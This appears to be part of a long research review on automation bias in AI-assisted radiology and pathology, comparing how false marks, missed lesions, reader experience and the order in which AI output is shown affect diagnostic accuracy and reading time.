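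The British CAD trial offers indirect evidence. Readers rated how suspicious each area they noted on their paper forms looked, from 1 to 5, which let Alberdi and colleagues separate noticing an area from finding it suspicious. False marks made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to note an area of normal tissue, but only 4.9 points more likely to rate it 3 or more, which would probably mean recall. So readers often looked at a falsely marked area and rejected it, but sometimes the mark also raised their suspicion.

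The 4.7-point drop in how often readers noted cancerous areas that the aid had not marked came with a 3.7-point drop in how often they rated them suspicious. Most of the loss therefore came from areas that readers left off the form. Readers may not have seen these areas, or they may have seen them, noticed that they had no mark, and dismissed them. Paper reports cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

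The group also found that, among the best 10% to 20% of readers, correct marks seemed to make errors more likely on cancers of moderate difficulty. This is harder to explain by a shorter search, because a mark should draw the eye. These readers probably saw the cancers and judged them harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who see many false marks may learn to be less suspicious of a borderline area once the aid has marked it. They conclude that readers used the marks to judge areas they had already found, although the manufacturer advised against this. The analysis was exploratory and drew on a single trial, whose readers had no earlier experience with CAD.

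Researchers could settle much of the question by combining these methods. They would track readers' eyes as they read images containing cancers that the aid had missed, both with and without its output, with half the readers starting in each condition. They would check how long readers had looked at each cancer they failed to report. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the drop in median sensitivity corresponds to roughly 45 extra misses across the ten readers. The problem would be search if, in most of those misses, the reader had never looked at the cancer, and judgement if the reader had looked at it for a second or more.

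Some misses would still be ambiguous. If a reader looks straight at a cancer for a third of a second and moves on, the miss counts as a recognition error. The lack of a computer mark might have made the reader less ready to see anything there, even though they neither skipped the area nor talked themselves out of a suspicion.

### When the aid agrees with a wrong first view

Strictly defined, confirmation bias requires the reader to have already reached a conclusion. Suppose a radiologist mistakes a cancer for normal tissue, then sees that the aid has not marked it and becomes more confident in that judgment. This is common if readers and aids tend to miss the same cancers, as in the British trial, where unaided readers missed more than half of the cancers that the aid missed.

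When a computer aid confirms a reader's wrong answer, the answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers misses the harm. The harm is that the reader no longer takes steps such as looking again, checking earlier images or asking a colleague. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong diagnosis after AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Many of those doctors would presumably have kept their diagnosis without AI, so the two-thirds figure overstates the harm AI caused.

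Rosbach and colleagues came closest to a direct test in medical imaging, but they used tissue slides rather than radiological images. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each image. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests give unreliable results when a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate. The estimates came from a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the others.

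The researchers looked at cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. They compared cases in which the AI's estimate was close to the expert's first one, and wrong in the same direction, with cases in which it was further away. The weights in the table come from a statistical model that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's.

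| Measure | AI within 15 points of first estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI more weight when it roughly agreed with them, and they were more confident in their wrong answers. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of confirmation bias, arguing that merely stubborn experts would give the AI the same weight whether or not it agreed with them.

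The evidence is weaker than the weights suggest. The simpler measure of reliance differs by only 0.06. When the two estimates are close, it is also hard to determine with a model which one the expert followed. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later paper by the same researchers, warns of this problem when the person and the adviser have seen the same information. An expert's estimates also vary from one occasion to the next. If a first estimate differed from the AI's by only a few points, much of that gap may have been random variation that did not recur two weeks later, which would make the first estimate seem to have had little influence.

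The researchers also chose the two sets of cases differently. They required all the estimates to err in the same direction only when the AI was close, which excluded experts who had moved past the correct answer. The difference in confidence could arise because the AI and the experts tend to agree on images that look straightforward. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have helped to rule out some of these explanations.

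The experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown, and the screen blurred the image before the time ran out. Rosbach and colleagues expected the time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it had weakened the bias. For each extra point of difference between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

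A simpler interpretation is that hurried experts may only have relied more on the AI in general. An expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI, whether or not it agrees with them, would produce the figure of 0.65, and one who always moves 44% of the way would produce 0.56. The researchers separately found that average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that time pressure protects against confirmation bias.

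*Stuck on Suggestions* appears to analyse the same experiment, so it extends the earlier results rather than independently confirming them. It counts estimates as correct if they fall on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 judgements with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold, going from right to wrong in 38 and from wrong to right in 29. The 38 harmful changes are 7% of the 560 judgements, a rate the researchers first reported in a shorter paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024).

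The experts' average error still fell from about 14 percentage points without AI to 12 with it, even though the AI moved more of their estimates to the wrong side of the line than to the correct side. Some of the 67 changes would probably have happened without AI.

There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 points instead of 19, but with so few cases and such variable errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the countdown increased reliance is stronger because it comes from nearly all of the judgements.

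Radiologists can learn more about judgement than about search from these experiments, because the pathologists were shown the relevant cells and did not have to find a hidden lesion. A radiologist short of time might rely more on the aid, as the pathologists did, but might also leave parts of the image unexamined. Another difference is that time pressure in a clinic comes from a long list of waiting cases, whereas the pathologists had a ten-second limit for each image.

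## Whether experience protects readers

The pathology experts followed wrong estimates despite their training, and radiologists with many years in practice did the same in some experiments. In other experiments, experienced readers ignored wrong output that misled trainees.

Researchers disagree partly because "experience" can mean years in practice, specialisation in one type of image, skill measured on a test or familiarity with the aid, and a radiologist may have one without the others. They also measure different outcomes. Some count how often wrong output misleads a reader, while others measure how much accuracy the reader gains overall. A weak reader who accepts every suggestion from a good aid will adopt all its errors and still become more accurate.

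### Wrong grades from a sham AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared radiologists at three levels of experience. In this experiment, described earlier, a sham AI suggested the wrong BI-RADS grade for 12 of 50 mammograms, all 12 among the last 40.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
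| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Correct grades when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and months of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives longer averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, which are probably the radiologists' total time in radiology. If so, the middle group had over five years in radiology but only about one year with mammograms. It did little better than the least experienced group when the suggestions were wrong, so years in practice seem to have helped little without experience reading mammograms.

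Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers, but told RSNA he was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

The radiologists never graded the mammograms without the AI, which is a serious gap in the design. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The difference between the last two rows of the table therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The very experienced group may also have done better with wrong suggestions simply because its members were better at grading mammograms.

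A simple model gives a rough idea of how the two effects might divide. Suppose that a reader adopts the AI's suggestion with probability *f*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise gives their own grade, which is correct with probability *a*. Then:

accuracy with right suggestions = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − *f*) × *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *f*, and *a* follows from either line. The table shows the results for the three groups.

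| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions adopted (*f*) | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Accuracy without AI (*a*) | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Gain from a right suggestion | 30 points | 24 points | 10 points |
| Loss from a wrong suggestion | 30 points | 32 points | 27 points |

On these assumptions, wrong suggestions harmed all three groups about equally. The very experienced readers adopted fewer of them, but had more correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. Gains from right suggestions differed much more between the groups.

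The model also implies that an aid improves a reader's average accuracy only if it is right more often than the reader. The sham AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. Its suggestions would have raised the inexperienced group's accuracy on those cases by about 12 points and lowered the very experienced group's by about one.

The model probably overstates the harm to experts, who may recognise some wrong suggestions and reject them. It also assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were as easy to grade as the others. Testing these assumptions would require unaided readings.

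The inexperienced radiologists seem to have known that their own grades were unreliable. They rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading skill at two. Preferring the AI's answer was reasonable if they would have been right only half the time on their own. But a rating of nine was too high for an aid that made 12 errors in 50 cases.

Experience mattered most when the sham AI's suggestions overstated the danger. In those cases, Dratsch and colleagues found an average bias score of 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced readers and 1.2 among very experienced readers. Suggestions that understated the danger could lead a reader to miss a cancer, but they do not report a similar difference for these in their abstract.

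### Trainees and false marks

The brain aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues included the unaided readings that the mammography experiment lacked. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. The nine readers were three trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system. The researchers told the readers to look at the aid's marks before the original images.

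Ten of the 20 scans had a false mark, usually on a harmless feature that can look like an aneurysm, such as a loop in an artery. The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (an aneurysm is certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). In each table cell, the first figure is for readings without AI and the second is for readings with it.

| Measure | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
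|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely marked sites rated "certainly absent" | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for these sites, out of 30 readings | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Sensitivity for aneurysms | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

The trainees' ratings, MRI recommendations and sensitivity all changed by statistically significant amounts. Their drop in specificity was not significant, and neither was any change in the other two groups. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually trusting trainee could have strongly influenced that group's results.

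The aid both helped and misled trainees more than it did other readers. With AI, the trainees together found all 36 of the aneurysms they could have found (12 each), compared with about 25 without it, but they also recommended 12 more MRI scans for normal blood vessels.

That balance would be worse in a clinic, where aneurysms are much rarer. Kim and colleagues consider an aid with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, used where 2% of patients have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 18 and falsely flag about 162. If trainees responded as they did in the experiment, they would find five or six more aneurysms but recommend about 65 more unnecessary MRI scans. They might learn to distrust the marks, since only about one in ten would be correct, and a senior colleague checking their reports could cancel some of the scans.

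Experienced readers may also follow up marks they believe are false. Two radiologists in the experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked site for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A patient can therefore have a needless scan even when the radiologist recognizes a false mark, if the radiologist is afraid to ignore it.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

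Trainees were also less likely to notice errors in an experiment using PET/CT scans of patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. These scans show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which collects in many cancers but also in some normal tissue. In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow* (2024), Frood, Willaime and colleagues had three trainees, three junior consultants and three senior consultants report on 15 scans, then report on them again six weeks later using software that outlined the disease.

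Radiologists had actually prepared the outlines, which were correct on five scans, included normal tissue on another five and left out some of the disease on the remaining five. After each scan, the readers answered a questionnaire on whether the AI had missed disease or marked disease that wasn't there. Trainees missed the error in 13 of 30 cases (43%), compared with 3 of 28 for junior consultants and 3 of 30 for senior consultants.

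Yet the trainees' reports were no worse with the outlines. Two senior specialists scored the reports without knowing which had involved AI. The trainees' scores rose in four cases, fell in four and stayed the same in 37, so most of the errors the trainees missed did not lead to worse reports. Frood and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have been too tired to complete the questionnaire carefully, so the 43% may overstate how often the outlines misled them.

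With the software, the median time per scan also fell from 15.1 to 12.2 minutes for senior consultants, but it barely changed for trainees, from 18.1 to 18.0. Everyone used the outlines in the second session, so some of the consultants' saving may have come from having reported on the same scans before.

### Who gains from an aid

Several studies suggest that less experienced readers gain more from AI. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies. In the studies they could combine, average sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% with AI, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. Thirteen of the 34 studies had usable results for individual readers, and several of these suggested that less experienced readers gained more. But half of the 34 studies had five readers or fewer, so an experience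 group might include only one or two people.

Earlier research on chest imaging had produced conflicting results. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, another review, cites six studies in which less experienced doctors benefited more and two in which more experienced doctors did.

A much larger analysis, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found no reliable pattern among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Its data came from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence. The sample combined 107 radiologists from that experiment's first design with the 33 in Vietnam.

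The researchers measured each radiologist's gain as how much AI narrowed the average gap between the radiologist's stated probabilities and the panel's. The half of the radiologists who gained most came about 0.5 points closer to the panel with AI, while the other half moved about 0.4 points further away. They tried to predict which half each radiologist would fall into from three traits: having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before.

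The radiologists' traits did not predict who would improve more. Those expected to improve more gained an average of 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09. No single trait predicted improvement either. Each average had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a modest difference between the groups is still possible.

This result conflicts less with those of Dratsch and colleagues than it may seem to, because an average gain combines cases where the aid was right with cases where it was wrong. If a junior radiologist follows an aid often and a senior one rarely, the junior gains more when the aid is right and may lose more when it is wrong, so their average gains could be the same. Yu and colleagues also studied working radiologists, who read chest X-rays routinely, so their sample could reveal little about a trainee in the first months of a new specialty.

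The accuracy of the AI's output predicted its effect on radiologists much better than their experience did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings were in this least accurate group, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate one.

### Skill measured on a test

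Years in practice are a poor substitute for a direct measure of skill. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* describes two radiologists who assessed lung cancers on CT with and without an AI model. The one with 26 years of experience improved significantly with the model, while the one with 15 years, who had been more accurate without it, did not. Two readers prove very little, but comparing them by years would suggest that the model helps more experienced readers more, while comparing them by skill would suggest that it helps less skilled readers more.

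Povyakalo and colleagues measured readers' ability directly when they reanalysed the British CAD trial. They calculated each reader's score as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who cannot tell cancers from normal cases scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. Without CAD, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. CAD slightly helped the 44 weaker readers on easier cancers and hindered the six best, who scored at least 0.65, on the hardest ones.

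Without CAD, the best readers recalled 40% of the 15 hardest cancers, while the weaker readers recalled 29% and CAD marked 27%. On the 45 easier cancers, the best readers recalled 92%, the weaker readers recalled 90%, and CAD marked 82%. The best readers' advantage was therefore largest on the hardest cancers, where CAD was least reliable, so following CAD there would make their judgements worse.

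This explanation is plausible, but the trial does not establish it. When Povyakalo and colleagues separated the cancers that CAD had marked correctly from those it had not, they found no significant effect on the best readers for either group of cancers. With six readers, such a comparison could easily miss a real effect.

Part of the drop may be due to luck, because readers picked for doing well once tend to do less well the next time. Yu and colleagues show that this effect can mislead. When they measured skill and gain on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more from AI, by 0.36 points for every extra point of unaided error. When they measured skill and gain on separate sets of cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

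Povyakalo and colleagues used the same unaided readings both to identify the best readers and to calculate the effect of CAD. Their reply that ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated is not very reassuring, because the p-value was 0.08, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Measuring skill and the effect of CAD on separate cases would be a better test, although splitting the 15 hardest cancers would leave few for each measurement.

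Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually still more accurate with it, and this held up when they used separate cases. The AI changed some answers but did not bring all the radiologists to the same level, so a hospital that gives its weakest readers an aid should not assume they will read as well as its strongest.

### Scepticism and individual differences

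Doctors who say they distrust AI may follow it anyway. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues sent eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

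The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but they were no less likely to accept it. The other doctors rated both sources about equally. Both groups made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source had no significant effect on their accuracy.

Expertise in reading X-rays gave some protection. The table shows how participants responded to the two wrong diagnoses.

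| Response | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |
| Accepted one | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |

On average, radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 62%. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody diagnosed the cases without advice. Participants got credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if the alternative they gave was also wrong.

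Gaube and colleagues found that years of experience, attitude to AI and the other traits they measured did not significantly predict which doctors were "susceptible", meaning that they accepted both wrong diagnoses. But two diagnoses are too few to tell whether a doctor is susceptible. If every radiologist had tossed a coin over each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently gullible and others consistently critical, although it is good evidence that wrong advice influences doctors in general.

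It also does not settle whether familiarity with an aid protects readers. Knowing about AI in general, or having used other AI tools, is different from knowing where one particular aid makes mistakes. Familiarity with an aid may also just make readers more willing to accept its output, as it may have done among the radiologists who used the pulmonary embolism aid.

### False marks, missing marks and hard cases

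The type of error may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A false mark directs the reader to a particular place, where specialist knowledge is useful. A neuroradiologist who has seen hundreds of looping arteries can dismiss the mark, while a trainee may not know what else the marked spot could be. This fits the aneurysm results and the finding that bias fell with experience when the sham AI's suggestions were too high.

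When a computer aid does not mark a cancer, specialist knowledge helps only if the reader looks there anyway. Even the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read with it than without it. According to Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser wrote in an editorial that the experienced readers had judged false marks well but were vulnerable when the AI missed a cancer.

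Kim and colleagues did not test cases in which the aid missed an aneurysm, so they showed only that their very experienced readers were resilient to false marks. Many of the nine readers assumed the manufacturer had designed the aid to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. Neuroradiologists who assume this could be as vulnerable as anyone else when the aid fails to mark an aneurysm.

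Two results do not fully fit this explanation. In the lymphoma experiment, trainees' reports in 3 of 15 cases left out disease that the outlines had omitted, while consultants made that error in none of 29. In the chest X-ray experiment, Yu and colleagues found that probabilities that were too high did more harm than probabilities that were too low by the same amount. Radiologists in that experiment tended to overestimate, so low probabilities from the aid may often have corrected them. The aid's most extreme underestimates, which are most like a missed lesion, were too rare to give a clear result.

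The difficulty of the case probably matters too. Lymphoma often stands out brightly on a PET/CT scan, so a consultant can see disease that has no outline around it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did the most damage when the abnormality was somewhere readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Experts have strong opinions of their own about easy cases, so wrong output is less likely to sway them. Even they may be unsure about a hard case, and a wrong suggestion or a missing mark can then determine their reading.

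Trainees are unsure more often, so an aid's output influences them more, whether it is right or wrong. An aid may therefore help them most and also mislead them most, as in the aneurysm experiment.

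## Whether readers should see the image before the output

A clinic can choose when its readers see the aid's output, even though it cannot quickly make them more experienced. Readers who look at the image first can form an opinion before the aid influences it. This may protect them from incorrect output, but it may also make them slower to accept correct output.

### The three display orders

The three displays differ in when the radiologist commits to an answer. With a second-reader display, the radiologist makes an initial judgement, which some systems record, before the marks appear and gives a final answer afterwards. With a concurrent display, the radiologist gives only one answer. With an on-request display, the radiologist notices something suspicious and requests the aid's output on it before answering.

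| Display | When the reader commits to an answer | How the output can help | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-reader | Before the output and again after it | Points to lesions the reader overlooked | Searching carelessly because marks will follow; dismissing correct marks that conflict with the first answer |
| Concurrent | Once, after seeing the output | Guides the search and informs each decision | Looking mainly at marked places; starting from the aid's opinion |
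| On-request | Usually once, after any requests | Helps the reader judge a suspicious area | Never learning of lesions the reader overlooked; not asking |

### Why early CAD came after the unaided reading

Samulski and colleagues (2010) explain in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* that CAD marks appeared after the unaided reading because their developers meant them as a check for oversights. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires radiologists to view the images without CAD before they use it.

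In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the unaided reader recalls 45 of the 60 with cancer. If the reader makes these decisions before seeing the aid's marks and may only add recalls afterwards, those 45 women will still be recalled even if the aid is very bad. The only harm the marks can then do is cause unnecessary recalls.

The guarantee fails if readers dismiss a suspicious area because the aid has not marked it, or if they search less carefully at the start because they expect the marks to show whatever they miss. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when reading without CAD.

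The large American studies of CAD counted cancers and recalls, so they do not show how often radiologists finished reading before they looked at the marks. Nishikawa and colleagues found that readers in experiments dismissed many of the correct marks.

### The on-request display built at Nijmegen

Researchers at Nijmegen in the Netherlands thought CAD was addressing the wrong problem. Radiologists often see a cancer but misjudge it, so the researchers built a workstation to help them judge what they see. When a reader clicks on a suspicious place in the mammogram and the aid has found something there, the workstation outlines the region and scores how likely it is to be cancer. The reader cannot display all the marks at once.

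Samulski and colleagues tested the workstation with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had some skill in reading mammograms. All nine read 120 cases with and without the aid, in separate sessions with the order balanced. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that screening had missed but that experts could see in retrospect.

The table shows the average share of cancers that readers located correctly at false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. The last column shows the result of a formula that averaged the aid's scores with the readers' unaided scores for the places they had reported.

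| Readers | Without the aid | With the aid on request | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists (5) | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Radiologists (4) | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The improvement across all nine readers was statistically significant. The radiologists gained less than the non-radiologists, and one of them did worse with the aid. The radiologists would have gained more from the formula, which suggests they gave the output too little weight, but four radiologists are too few to be confident of this. They had also practised on fewer cases than the non-radiologists.

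Readers left about half of the aid's 546 false regions unqueried, so those regions never distracted them. But on average they also neither queried nor reported 6.5 of the 41 regions where the aid had correctly found cancer. Ordinary marks would at least have drawn their attention to these regions. The aid missed seven of the 40 cancers, and a reader who clicked on one of those would have received no response, which could weaken a correct suspicion.

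*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared the on-request display with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 examinations twice, once with each display. In the session with ordinary marks, they recorded their findings before and after the marks appeared. Their score for locating cancers at low false-positive rates was 0.57 unaided and did not change with ordinary marks, but it was 0.62 with output on request.

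This result favours the on-request display, but the order may not be the only reason. The on-request display gave a score with each mark, which traditional CAD usually did not. The readers' unaided score may also be too low, because they knew that marks would follow and may have searched less carefully. That would exaggerate the benefit of the on-request display.

Both experiments concerned masses, which radiologists often see but misjudge. Specks of calcium are easier to overlook. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, Hupse says that most radiologists find CAD helpful for detecting them. An on-request display cannot point out specks that the reader has not noticed, so ordinary marks may still be better for finding calcium.

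Researchers at Nijmegen have since returned to the question with current AI. In July 2025, Gommers told RSNA that the group was comparing output shown only on request with output shown as soon as an examination opens. AuntMinnie reports that these studies include eye tracking, partly to learn how radiologists search when the AI's output is uncertain.

### Testing the order on students

Kunar tested display order on students, who can judge many more images than radiologists have time for. In each of two experiments, 20 people from a University of Warwick participant pool judged 1,000 mammograms with each display. They had no previous training in reading mammograms. One image in ten contained a cancer, which Kunar had copied from one of four real cases. On the images with cancer, the simulated aid marked the cancer in 60%, marked only a wrong place in 20% and marked nothing in the other 20%.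 It put a false mark on a quarter of the normal images.

| Experiment and display | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Marks from the start | 26% | 30% |
| 1: Marks on request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| 2: Marks from the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2: Marks always shown after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, students with the on-request display asked to see the marks on only 34% of images, so they read mostly unaided. This probably explains why they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. When they did ask, false marks misled them more often than when the marks were shown from the start.

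In the second experiment, answering first reduced misses mainly when the aid had marked the wrong place. When the aid had marked the cancer correctly, students who answered first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start. Kunar suggests that confirmation bias led students who had already called an image normal to dismiss a correct mark.

The reduction in misses may not mean that students found more cancers. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so a student who first answered "normal" and then trusted a false mark would get credit for detecting a cancer elsewhere in the image. Kunar found that students spent only about half a second on their second answer, so they probably did not search again. However, if students had trusted false marks more, false alarms on normal images should also have risen, and they did not.

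Kunar recommends reading the image first as the default in all clinical settings. The evidence is weak, because the students' first answers took little more than a second on average and their aid was much less accurate than current ones. The harm from dismissing marks would matter more if the aid marked more of the cancers correctly. Kunar also argues that the results count against Du-Crow's worry about careless first searches, but the experiment had no condition without CAD, so it cannot show whether expecting the marks made students search less.

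Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, got better results by hiding the output at first. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 University of Utah students looked for a letter T among distractors such as the letter L. Students were more likely to miss targets that the aid had missed when marks appeared from the start. This effect was stronger when 10% of images had a target than when 50% did.

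Another 31 students saw the aid's output only after they had selected a region. The aid's misses no longer made students more likely to miss a target, and the aid helped slightly when targets were rare. One likely reason is that these students could not see which items lacked a mark, so they had no reason to become less suspicious of unmarked items. Kunar points out that Drew and colleagues compared each display with unaided searching, rather than directly with the other display.

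The two sets of results are compatible because "on request" meant different things. Kunar's students decided whether to see the marks after they had answered, while Drew's consulted the aid about a particular place during their search. Drew's students also earned points for good searches, which gave them a reason to use the aid. The Nijmegen workstation is closer to Drew's design, and the four radiologists who used it queried nearly half of the regions the aid had found.

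### Protecting a right answer and keeping a wrong one

Professional readers also hold on to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could change their answers.

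The table's accuracy rows cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, because the correct answers for those findings were more reliable.

| Measure | Output from the start | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
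| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the output from the start raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, showing the output first produces more correct answers if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the groups were small and the differences uncertain. It also treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad.

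The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Afterward, 11% of their answers still differed from the AI's. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, so about two-thirds of the answers they kept despite the AI's disagreement must have been wrong. However, a majority vote among other radiologists determined which answers counted as right, and the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which radiologists tended to disagree.

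Radiologists who read the image first have their own reading to compare with the output, so they may notice when the two conflict. But they have also already reached an answer, and changing it means reopening the case and admitting they may have been wrong. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the effort of reassessing a case makes later output easier to disregard. Output that agrees with a wrong first answer can also entrench it by removing the reason to look again.

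Knowing how often the output is right when it conflicts with the reader is not enough to decide which order is better. In the German screening study PRAIM, most alerts on exams that a radiologist had read as normal did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists who never changed their minds would usually have been right, but they would have missed cancer in 204 women. Reading the image first therefore works best if readers look again when the output disagrees with them, even when they expect to keep their first answer.

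In the veterinary experiment, when radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered before seeing the AI's output wanted a second opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% among those who saw the output from the start.

### The cost in reading time

Reading the image before seeing the output could take longer because the reader has to return to the image after the output appears. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven studies of chest CT published between 2010 and 2022. The table lists its estimates with two other comparisons with unaided reading.

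| Source and display | Images | Change in average reading time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, second-reader | Chest CT | 78 seconds longer |
| Singh and colleagues, concurrent | Chest CT | 11 seconds shorter |
| *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, concurrent | Chest radiographs | 5 seconds longer |
| Samulski and colleagues, on-request | Mammograms | 1 second longer |

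The estimate of an extra 78 seconds per scan comes from three studies, and its confidence interval runs from 58 seconds shorter to 213 seconds longer. If the estimate is right, a radiologist who reads 30 scans a day would need about 39 more minutes, which would matter in a busy clinic. The estimate for concurrent display comes from two studies, and its interval extends about eight minutes in either direction, so it provides almost no evidence on whether concurrent display saves time.

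The two studies behind the concurrent estimate also timed a second-reader display, which lengthened reading by an average of 96 seconds. This suggests that the order itself affects reading time, but two studies are too few to show by how much. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which concurrent display was faster than second-reader display but led to slightly poorer performance.

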